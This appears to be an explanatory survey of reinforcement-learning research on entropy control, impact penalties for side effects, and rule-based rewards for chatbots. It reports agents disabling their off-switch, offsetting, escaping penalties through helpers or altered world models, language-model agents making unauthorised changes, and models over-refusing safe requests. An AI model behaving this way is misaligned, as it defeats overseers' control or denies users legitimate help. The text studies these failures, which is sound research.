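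Cui and colleagues restrict the tokens that reduce entropy most. For each token, they multiply how far its log-probability is above average by how far its advantage is above average. A small share of tokens have very high products. Clip-Cov leaves some of these out of the update, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to tokens in this group. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the researchers' guide to running their methods in that training software, reports that after entropy levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov.

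Verma's fifth version combined Clip-Cov with Clip-Higher. The swings in entropy shrank, and Verma first recorded that it had settled at 0.73, but corrected this because entropy was still drifting down towards 0.64 at step 750. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy on two sets of simple questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points, so the slow decline in entropy did no harm there.

Three groups have trained models on versions of the same mathematics dataset and compared these methods with plain GRPO. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, tested an ordinary entropy bonus, and Hu and colleagues tested one with an adaptive weight. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

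| Experiment | Model | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.2 | +1.8 | +2.0 | not tested |
| verl | Qwen2.5-32B | +1.4 | +4.5 | +6.4 | not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | +1.1 | −0.7 | not tested | −0.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +2.2 | +1.7 | not tested | −1.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | −2.5 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
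| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +1.8 | not tested | not tested | +2.9 |

The groups' results on Qwen2.5-7B differ strikingly, though they used different sets of benchmarks, and Hu and colleagues tested Clip-Higher as part of the full DAPO recipe. Clip-Cov improved performance by 1.8 points in its inventors' experiments but reduced it in the other two groups' experiments. Its inventors reported larger gains on a 32-billion-parameter model, but neither of the other groups tested a model of that size.

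Chen and colleagues' own method sets the clipping limits according to a token's probability, with wider limits for unlikely tokens and narrower ones for likely tokens. It also changes the limits during training, for example to raise entropy in the first half and lower it in the second. That schedule improved scores by 4.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only about 0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B.

Another approach keeps the bonus but restricts it to tokens where variety could matter. A long solution contains many tokens of formatting and connecting phrases, and making these more random does not help the model find another solution. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers only the most likely tokens at each position, which excludes the many unlikely tokens that would produce nonsense. It gives most of the bonus to positions where the remaining candidates have similar probabilities, and adds a penalty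 if entropy at those positions falls too far below its level early in training. The gradient does not pass through the calculation that selects the positions, so training cannot raise the bonus by changing which positions are selected.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the method answered each problem several times, and its most common answer was right 41.6 percent of the time on average. This majority-vote score was 35.5 percent after plain GRPO and 38.7 percent with an adaptive bonus on all tokens. For single answers, the new method was barely ahead of the adaptive bonus, at 32.7 percent against 32.4 percent. Its majority-vote score fell to 38.3 percent without the selection of positions and to 38.8 percent without the penalty for low entropy.

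### Does more entropy mean better reasoning?

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), finds that researchers have reached strong results both with and without an entropy bonus, and suggests that its importance depends heavily on the setting. Rewarding lower entropy can also work. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal et al. (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only to lower its entropy, without any correct answers. It matched or beat the same model trained with GRPO on 60,000 labelled examples. The model evidently already had abilities that it used better once its outputs became less random.

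Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six methods and found that entropy did not predict which models would reason best. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its two models solved 61 and 71 percent of a sample of problems from MATH. In a Clip-Cov run, accuracy fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps as the responses grew to the maximum length and almost none gave a final answer in the required form. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model size, so the rankings could change with another run.

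Their measurements suggest why average entropy is a poor proxy for what designers want, which is a variety of good solutions. In all 12 trained models, the tokens of wrong answers had higher entropy than those of correct ones, so a high average may mostly reflect uncertainty in failed attempts. Even among correct answers, entropy can come from different wordings of the same solution. When Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by method, every trained model with enough data to measure had lost some of its original variety.

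## Can an agent be penalised for side effects?

An impact penalty penalises an agent for changing its environment in general, so designers do not have to list every side effect to avoid, such as breaking a vase. Amodei and colleagues argued in 2016 that an objective covering one aspect of an environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause great disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

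Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an AI system that completes its task but otherwise makes almost no difference to the world. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes one of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals for measuring this. The designers choose billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The system estimates what each would have been if nobody had ever turned it on, and is penalised for moving them away from those values. The facts must be fairly coarse, because every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms.

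Banning irreversible changes would be simpler than penalising them, but it would rule out tasks that require such changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the agent can still break the eggs because the reward for the omelette is large, but it would not break a vase for the small gain from a shortcut.

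### Baseline, deviation and weight

Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, give the agent at each step the reward

r − λ·d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline, the state with which the designers compare it. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference, and λ is its weight. Researchers have mostly considered three baselines:

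- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

### Two ways to measure deviation

Suppose a crate sits in the middle of a row of three squares, and a robot can slide it one square per step. The robot can slide the crate left and back again, but the right-hand square is a corner, and the robot can't get the crate out of it. The state is the crate's position. With the stepwise baseline, we compare each move with leaving the crate where it is.

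Krakovna and colleagues propose a measure called relative reachability, which is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In a world without chance it equals γᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps from s to x and γ is a discount factor, and it is zero if the agent can never get there. Taking the maximum with zero means that a state which becomes easier to reach does not make up for one that becomes harder to reach. The table gives the reachability of each square with γ = 0.9.

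| Square to reach | If the crate stays | After sliding left | After sliding right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

Sliding the crate left lowers the reachability of the middle square by 0.1 and of the right square by 0.09, so the deviation is 0.19 divided by 3, or 0.063. Sliding it right puts the other two squares permanently out of reach, so the deviation is 1.9 divided by 3, or 0.633. The irreversible move is therefore penalised ten times as much. Without discounting (γ = 1), the deviation would be 0 for the reversible move and 0.667 for the irreversible one.

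Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure deviation by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest total discounted reward of type i that the agent could collect if it took action a and then pursued only that reward. The numerator adds up how much the action changes these amounts, in either direction. The denominator corrects for the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. If the designers doubled every auxiliary reward, the numerator and denominator would both double, so the ratio would stay the same.

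For the crate, suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, each giving 1 point per step while the crate is in one particular square. Keeping the crate in the rewarded square from now on gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, so each Q is ten times the corresponding reachability in the table. Sliding the crate left changes the three values by 1, 1 and 0.9, a total of 2.9. Sliding it right changes them by 9, 10 and 1, a total of 20. Dividing these totals by the 28 points attainable after doing nothing gives penalties of 0.10 and 0.71 before weighting. Unlike relative reachability, AUP also penalises the agent for the goal that became easier.

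The auxiliary rewards don't have to describe anything people value. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five could be enough in a small gridworld. They argue that this works because damage tends to affect many goals at once. Paint spilt on a factory floor, for example, interferes with every objective that needs the floor clean, so it probably also interferes with what the designers actually wanted.

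A 2020 variant, the future-tasks approach, rewards the agent for keeping possible later tasks within reach. Simplified from the formula that Naiff and Goel give, the reward is

(1/|S|) Σₓ γ^max(N(s; x), N(s′; x))

where N is again the number of steps needed. Leaving the crate alone earns 0.933, sliding it left 0.870 and sliding it right 0.300. The losses, 0.063 and 0.633, are the same as under relative reachability, and Naiff and Goel note that the two measures are equivalent when there is no chance involved. Because the exponent uses the larger number of steps, a state that would have been out of reach anyway earns nothing. The agent therefore gains nothing by keeping such a state available.

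### How a baseline can create new harm

Krakovna and colleagues tested different combinations of baseline and deviation measure in small gridworlds. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent removes the sushi, a fault known as interference. Once the person eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, and the agent would be penalised for that even though it did not cause it.

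In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. If the penalty were 1 point per step, the agent would lose almost 20 points over the 20-step episode for saving the vase. It can avoid most of this penalty by what researchers call offsetting, where it takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

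The Box world tests whether the penalty depends on how much damage the agent does. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner. On a slightly longer one, it pushes the box to a place where it can still move it. Krakovna and colleagues compared relative reachability with a simpler measure, unreachability, defined as 1 − R(s; s′), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Unreachability gives the maximum penalty of 1 for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Both pushes are irreversible because the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so they get the same penalty and the agent has no reason to prefer the longer route.

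The table shows scores for hidden true performance, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the unsafe behaviour. "High" means close to 1. The penalties use discounting.

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | none | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | high | high | 0 |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | 0 | high | high |
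| Relative reachability | Inaction | high | 0 | high |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | high | high | high |

AUP's measure, which counts changes in both directions, gave the same pattern as relative reachability. In the Sushi and Vase worlds, the agent behaved well or mostly well with no penalty, so the badly chosen penalties caused harm that the task reward alone did not. Relative reachability without discounting also passed all three tests with the inaction baseline. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so without discounting it incurs no penalty for the agent to offset.

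These results are a best case for every penalty, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each combination and kept the one with the highest true performance, a score that designers would not normally have. The gridworlds can therefore show that a penalty creates a bad incentive even at its best weight, but not that designers would find a good weight for the penalties that passed.

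### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because the agent is penalised for each change once, when it makes the change. However, a simple version misses effects that take time to appear. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still whole when the penalty for that action is calculated. After that, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing, so the baseline includes the breakage and the agent is never penalised for it.

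Turner and colleagues found the same problem in a world where the agent can disable its off-switch. Unless it does so within two steps, it shuts down before reaching the goal. Suppose the only auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step that the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, the value in their experiments, disabling the switch at once makes 250 points attainable. Doing nothing at the first step still leaves 249 attainable, because the agent could disable the switch at the second. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1 point before scaling, even though the agent would shut down if it kept doing nothing. Their basic AUP agent, which compared one step at a time, disabled the switch.

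The remedy is an inaction rollout, in which a model of the world predicts what would happen if the agent stopped acting. The penalty compares two of these predictions, one starting after the agent's action and the other after it does nothing instead. In the off-switch example, the agent stays on in the first prediction and shuts down in the second, so the penalty is large. Turner and colleagues compare the predictions at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, so the penalty includes every delayed effect.

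Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that these predictions allow an agent to jump but not to plan its landing. They also show that rollouts can discourage useful tidying up. An agent on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close it.

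Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both forms of offsetting. People want the agent to undo what it did along the way but not what it was asked to achieve. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of undoing, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. One proposed fix is to use the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. According to Lindner and colleagues, that reward might also outweigh harm done after the task is finished, and it gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model of the world to protect the consequences of the goal and let the agent offset everything else, but this approach works only for tasks with a definite goal.

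Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring side effects. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but designers would have to define such a baseline separately for each kind of task.

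### Which changes should count?

A penalty that counts only losses leaves an agent free to become better able to do what people want, but also free to disable its off-switch, since an agent that does so keeps more options than one that shuts down. When Krakovna and colleagues tested the inaction baseline in an environment with an off-switch, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for changes in both directions usually left it alone. Penalties based on unreachability were the exception, protecting the switch whether they counted only losses or changes in both directions. But penalising changes in both directions also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

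Measures based on the agent's own abilities have another gap, which Stuart Armstrong described in 2020 and Naiff and Goel summarise. AUP penalises an agent for any increase in what it can achieve, to discourage it from becoming more powerful. But the agent could build a helper that is not subject to the penalty, and the helper could become very powerful without changing what the agent itself can do. This works only if building the helper does not incur a large penalty and the agent does not control the helper once it starts to act, because the helper's abilities would otherwise count as the agent's own. Armstrong concluded that these conditions restrict the agent very little. Persuading a person to do the work could have the same effect.

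Relative reachability does not have this loophole, because it counts a loss of the agent's own options even when the agent has a helper. A powerful agent can still evade it by doing enormous damage while keeping its ability to reach other states. Measures of the world itself, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of facts, are less vulnerable because they count a change no matter who makes it, but they depend on a good choice of facts. In another of Armstrong's examples, a system calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits in a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison.

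Lindner and colleagues give a more ordinary example. An AI system runs a chemical plant that can use several reactions, and it is penalised for the total mass of waste it releases. Some reactions produce harmless oxygen and others produce poison. The penalty favours whichever reaction produces less waste, even if all of that waste is toxic. Changing the penalty's weight does not correct this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a lower one still favours less waste over safer waste. The designers could penalise poison more heavily, but then they would again have to specify what matters. An impact penalty reduces the number of values that designers must specify, but they still have to specify some.

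### SafeLife

Computing relative reachability exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other state, which takes nine numbers for the crate but 10¹⁸ for a world with a billion states. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, a set of much larger test worlds, and wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

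SafeLife uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread chaotically, and the agent can cause one just by walking past. The agent earns points for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green cells don't affect the reward, and SafeLife measures side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to this side-effect score.

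Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to these worlds with a single auxiliary reward, in three stages:

1. An agent explored at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, which reduced each view of the game to one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
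2. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could attain from each situation.
3. The agent trained on its task for 3.9 million steps while the weight of the penalty rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares AUP with PPO trained on the task reward alone, and with a simple penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state. The agents trained longer on the third task because they needed more time to converge.

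| Task | AUP's side effects relative to PPO | AUP's reward relative to PPO | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher | similar side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

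The simple penalty, which applies to any difference from the starting state, did well on side effects in the three tasks where little changes by itself. In those tasks, it comes close to the researchers' side-effect score. In the task with random new cells, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing, as one might expect when the baseline is the starting state and the world keeps changing.

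AUP's higher reward on two tasks is surprising because the penalty restricts the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues suggest that this may be true of a perfectly trained agent but not of one that is still learning. They also suggest that the penalty may have guided learning as a shaping reward does, but they did not test this explanation.

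The success of a single, meaningless auxiliary reward supports the idea that damage affects many goals at once. But the kind of reward mattered, because when the researchers replaced the autoencoder's number with a random combination of what the agent saw, side effects fell by 48 percent in the task with random new cells and only slightly, if at all, in the others. The results with four and eight auxiliary rewards surprised the researchers, because adding more auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds.

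The main comparison tested agents on the same eight worlds they had trained in. In further tests on the easiest task, every episode used a new world, and even the worst version of AUP had fewer side effects than PPO. These tests also showed that the range of useful weights can be narrow. The agent became more cautious when the final weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and stopped moving as the weight rose further.

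### When no weight is safe

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for doing its job by pushing the crate right, into the corner, 9 points for pushing it left, and nothing for staying still. With relative reachability, the robot pushes left at any penalty weight between about 1.8 and 142. At lower weights it pushes the crate into the corner, and at higher weights it does nothing.

Now suppose that every movement has large consequences, so that the deviation is 0.60 for pushing left and 0.63 for pushing right. The robot prefers pushing left to pushing right only if the weight is above 33, but it does nothing at any weight above 16. As the designers lower the weight from a high value, the robot therefore switches from doing nothing to pushing right, which causes the damage, without ever pushing left.

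Lindner and colleagues expect this wherever small actions have large effects, as in the weather. An agent with a better model of the world would have more trouble, since it could foresee more of the changes its movements cause. They suggest comparing the probabilities of different futures with and without the action, instead of two exact predictions. Most of the chaotic differences would then average out. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had built such a penalty.

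The details of the formula can also limit how high the weight can be set. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can collect no auxiliary reward. The agent therefore loses all the auxiliary reward it could have attained, so the scaled penalty is 1 and finishing yields 1 − λ. If the weight λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. According to Lindner and colleagues, designers who do this may skip the safe range, even if one exists. Naiff and Goel add that designers may not notice when they have left it, because an agent may foresee long-term effects of its actions that the designers do not.

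An agent that uses its own model of the world to calculate its impact can also lower the penalty by changing that model. Naiff and Goel consider this a serious and neglected problem, because an agent that believes its impact is small is free to pursue its goal. They suggest training models on human judgements of impact. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good would still agree that it is a large change, so impact may be easier to learn than the full range of human values. An agent could still find actions that the learned measure wrongly scores as harmless.

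### Side effects in language-model agents

Language-model agents can now send emails, edit calendars and delete files, so side effects have become a practical problem. Yet very little research applies impact penalties to these agents. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) note in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that work on side effects in these agents has mostly been about evaluation.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects by giving 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a list of permitted changes, and any other change counted as a side effect, apart from minor bookkeeping. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In one ambiguous task, a user asks the agent to forward an email from Alice, who has sent two with the same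 subject. An agent that picks one without asking may appear to have succeeded. Models acted without asking in 38.8 percent of runs on ambiguous tasks, and made unauthorised changes in 8.4 percent of runs on the others.

The rates ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both models achieved the goal in more than 85 percent of runs. Newer models have since come out, so the exact rates will date quickly. The measure records only whether the user had authorised a change, not how much harm it did. A list of permitted changes avoids the problems of a counterfactual baseline, but somebody has to write a list for every task.

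Instructing agents to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points. Raising the weight of an impact penalty causes a similar loss, although here the researchers changed only the instructions.

Kovalenko and Redchych label each tool by whether it computes something, reads data, makes a correctable change, or makes an irreversible one. Sending an email is irreversible because the recipients will have read it. The labels let a program check whether an agent asked before taking an irreversible step. On one set of test tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times. Training on good examples taught it to ask first when using familiar tools, but the habit only partly carried over to new ones. Further training to make specific bad actions less likely was no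 improvement on more training with the good examples.

The closest relative of AUP comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. It changes how an agent chooses among possible actions and leaves its training alone. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ Σᵢ|qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score for the action and a₀ is a cautious default. In AUP, each term inside the sum measures the agent's ability to pursue another goal. Here each qᵢ can be any score, including one from a smaller language model. The weight rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one, so that the rate of harm settles near a target that the designers choose.

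Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions. Five small models scored each action for concerns such as honesty and fairness. In one game, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5 percent without the penalty and 10.9 percent with a target of 10 percent, while the average game reward fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 15 percent, violations were 12.7 percent and the reward was 55.5, about the same as without the penalty. The method keeps the form of AUP, but its scores express particular ethical values, which the original research hoped to avoid specifying. It also needs feedback after each action on whether harm occurred. *LCO* (2026) likewise treats each choice by a language-model agent as a trade-off between task progress and possible side effects.

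A penalty for harm can also need a larger weight as agents improve. *PROVE* (2026) studies pairs of language-model agents that learn to accept each other's work without evidence. If the other agent is right 87 percent of the time, as in the paper's experiments, the weight of a harm penalty has to exceed about 11 before checking earns more reward than accepting. The required weight rises as the other agent becomes more reliable, because unsupported acceptance then causes harm less often. As the agents approach perfect reliability, the required weight grows without limit.

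Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, add a penalty during training, but only for actions that the designers have listed. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks by typing computer commands, and a program penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The model solved about 10 percent of the tasks with the penalty and 12 percent without it, a difference within the variation between runs. With the penalty, it also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become safer by doing less. Because the model rarely succeeded in either case, the experiment does not show whether the penalty would hold back a more capable agent.

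When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. They recommend penalising specific bad actions instead of a lack of progress, and pairing each penalty with a reward for the correct alternative, such as checking a condition before acting. They found that the model had to see a few examples of correct behaviour early in training, because it could not earn a reward for something it never tried. The designers wrote these rules by hand, and Li and Shi leave open how an agent could learn for itself which actions to penalise.

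## What happens when written rules become part of the reward?

The rules that Li and Shi wrote for their command-line agent were easy to check, because a program can recognise a command that deletes a database. Many rules for chatbots, such as refusing a request without lecturing the user, concern the meaning and tone of ordinary language. Developers therefore rely on people or language models to apply them, and bring them into training in three ways:

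- They score each response against the rules and add the score to the reward.
- They have a language model compare pairs of responses according to the rules, and train the reward model on its choices.
- They train the model on the text of the rules and the reasons for them, so that it can reason about them when it answers.

Only scoring the rules separately adds a term to the reward, with weights that designers can read and change. When rules guide the comparisons used to train a reward model, they become part of that model, and their influence depends on how much of its training data came from those comparisons. When a model reasons about the text of the rules, a rule may have no score, and the model has to judge how much it matters in each situation.

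### Scoring responses against rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered factual questions and had to follow 23 rules. DeepMind asked people about each rule separately and used their judgements to train a second reward model to detect violations. It then added this model's score to the one for how much people liked the response. According to DeepMind (2022), participants could still trick Sparrow into breaking a rule 8 percent of the time, while the original model broke rules roughly three times as often.

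Sparrow needed more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI replaced most of that human work with a language model. Their method has five steps:

1. The designers decide what kind of response each type of request should get. A request for criminal advice gets a brief refusal, a person who mentions suicidal feelings gets an empathetic one, and a request to classify a hateful text gets a normal answer.
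2. They break each ideal response into propositions that are either true or false, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user".
3. A language model, the grader, reads the response and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a score φ between 0 and 1.
4. Rules rank the combinations. For a criminal request, a polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, which ranks above compliance.
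5. The software fits a weight w for each score so that the total reward follows this ranking.

The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

where R_helpful is the helpfulness model's score. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, including one ideal response and one unacceptable one. For every pair in which one response should rank higher, the software minimises

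max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

This is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 1.0 to a polite refusal, 1.2 to a judgemental refusal and 3.0 to a response that helps with the crime. Weights of +4 for refusing and −1.2 for being judgemental bring the totals to 5.0, 4.0 and 3.0, which is the required order with gaps of exactly 1 point. The method has only about 20 scores for each type of response, so fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. When the researchers chose the weights by hand, the model generally refused safe requests more often.

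Rules in the reward work only as well as the grader, the language model that judges whether a response follows them. Mu and colleagues split the rules into propositions because language models answer specific questions more accurately than they apply a long policy. Even then, their largest grader was 94 percent accurate and their smallest only 44 percent. Models trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

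### Over-refusal

A safety term can make a model refuse requests it should answer, which researchers call over-refusal. Suppose a useful answer to a safe request earns 1 point, an answer to a harmful request loses λ points, and a refusal scores 0. If a request has probability p of being harmful, answering it earns (1 − p) − λp on average. The best policy therefore refuses whenever p is above 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, it refuses any request with more than a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and with λ = 99, any request with more than a 1 percent chance.

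Designers can lower λ, or set a limit on unsafe answers and let training adjust λ until the model meets that limit. They can also penalise unnecessary refusals. With λ = 9, a penalty of 8 points for refusing a safe request raises the threshold for refusing from 10 to 50 percent. OpenAI's rules similarly rank a refusal below a helpful answer when the request is safe.

Mu and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-4's size. The first two columns show OpenAI researchers' judgements, and the last shows the grader's ratings of replies to unsafe requests from real conversations.

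| Training | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Unsafe real requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule scores | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Training with the rule scores sacrificed a little safety but avoided most of the over-refusal. These results are from 2024, and the researchers who did the judging knew the policies well, so other people might have judged the responses differently.

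An earlier version of the model trained on human safety comparisons had refused every safe request in the test set, and so got a perfect safety score. The cause was an imbalance in the data. Annotators had ranked plenty of good refusals of harmful requests, but only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal as a bad example. The reward model therefore scored refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to cause this behavior. The researchers fixed it by adding refusals as bad examples.

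Rule scores avoid this failure because the grader penalises an unnecessary refusal as soon as the model produces one. Adding them to the overcautious human-trained reward reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points in a medium-sized model. But which rules apply depends on how the software labels the request. When it labelled a training prompt as safe to answer, people agreed only 85 percent of the time. If the label is wrong, the model can lose reward for a correct refusal.

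### Rules that guide the comparisons

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used rules to produce training data rather than a separate score. They called their list of 16 short principles a constitution. Under one principle, the better response is the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

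The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would, for instance, explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They asked it to criticise its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle, then rewrite the answer, and they repeated this up to four times. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did almost as well when they rewrote an answer without criticising it first. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

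In the second stage, this new model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and another language model chose the better one according to a randomly chosen principle. About 183,000 of these choices and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness were used to train a single reward model. Training then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF.

When a reward model learns a rule from comparisons, designers can't raise the rule's weight without producing new comparisons and training the model again. Mu and colleagues add that instructions can be lost when a reward model is trained, and that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the language model to decide what counts as harm.

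Evaluators judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human judgements of harm. Anthropic's earlier models had often avoided sensitive questions with stock replies such as "I can't answer that", because annotators had rewarded evasion. The new models almost never did this and usually explained their objections. Part of their advantage in harmlessness may come from the test itself, because Bai and colleagues told evaluators to prefer explanations to evasion.

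With too much training, the models became harsh towards users or added comforting boilerplate to most answers. When a user asked whether white people were superior to other races, one model rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Such phrases sound kind and harmless, so a reward model trained on these principles could easily score them highly even when they were out of place.

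Bai and colleagues tried several repairs. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and drew on all 16 principles when labelling comparisons. When the language model reasoned step by step before choosing the better response, it gave its choice a probability close to 100 percent. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which made the trained model's responses less extreme.

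This limit acts much like a lower weight on the rules. Score differences are log odds, so a 99 percent label corresponds to a difference of 4.6 points and a 60 percent label to 0.4. The researchers judged these repairs by reading responses and did not measure how much boilerplate each one removed.

### Rules or judgement?

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes two broad ways to guide a model: have it follow clear rules and decision procedures, or cultivate good judgement. Anthropic mostly favours judgement, arguing that a model has to understand the reasons for a behaviour to act well in situations nobody foresaw, and that rules can lead to bad results when followed too rigidly. For example, a rule requiring the US suicide hotline number that OpenAI's annotators favoured would be easy to check, but a model that understood the number's purpose would give a user in another country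 a local one.

Anthropic also acknowledges that rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026, Bloomberg) reports that they include a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. For such requests, an occasional unnecessary refusal does little harm compared with wrongly helping even once. In the formula for over-refusal, this means λ is so large that the best policy is to refuse almost every doubtful request.

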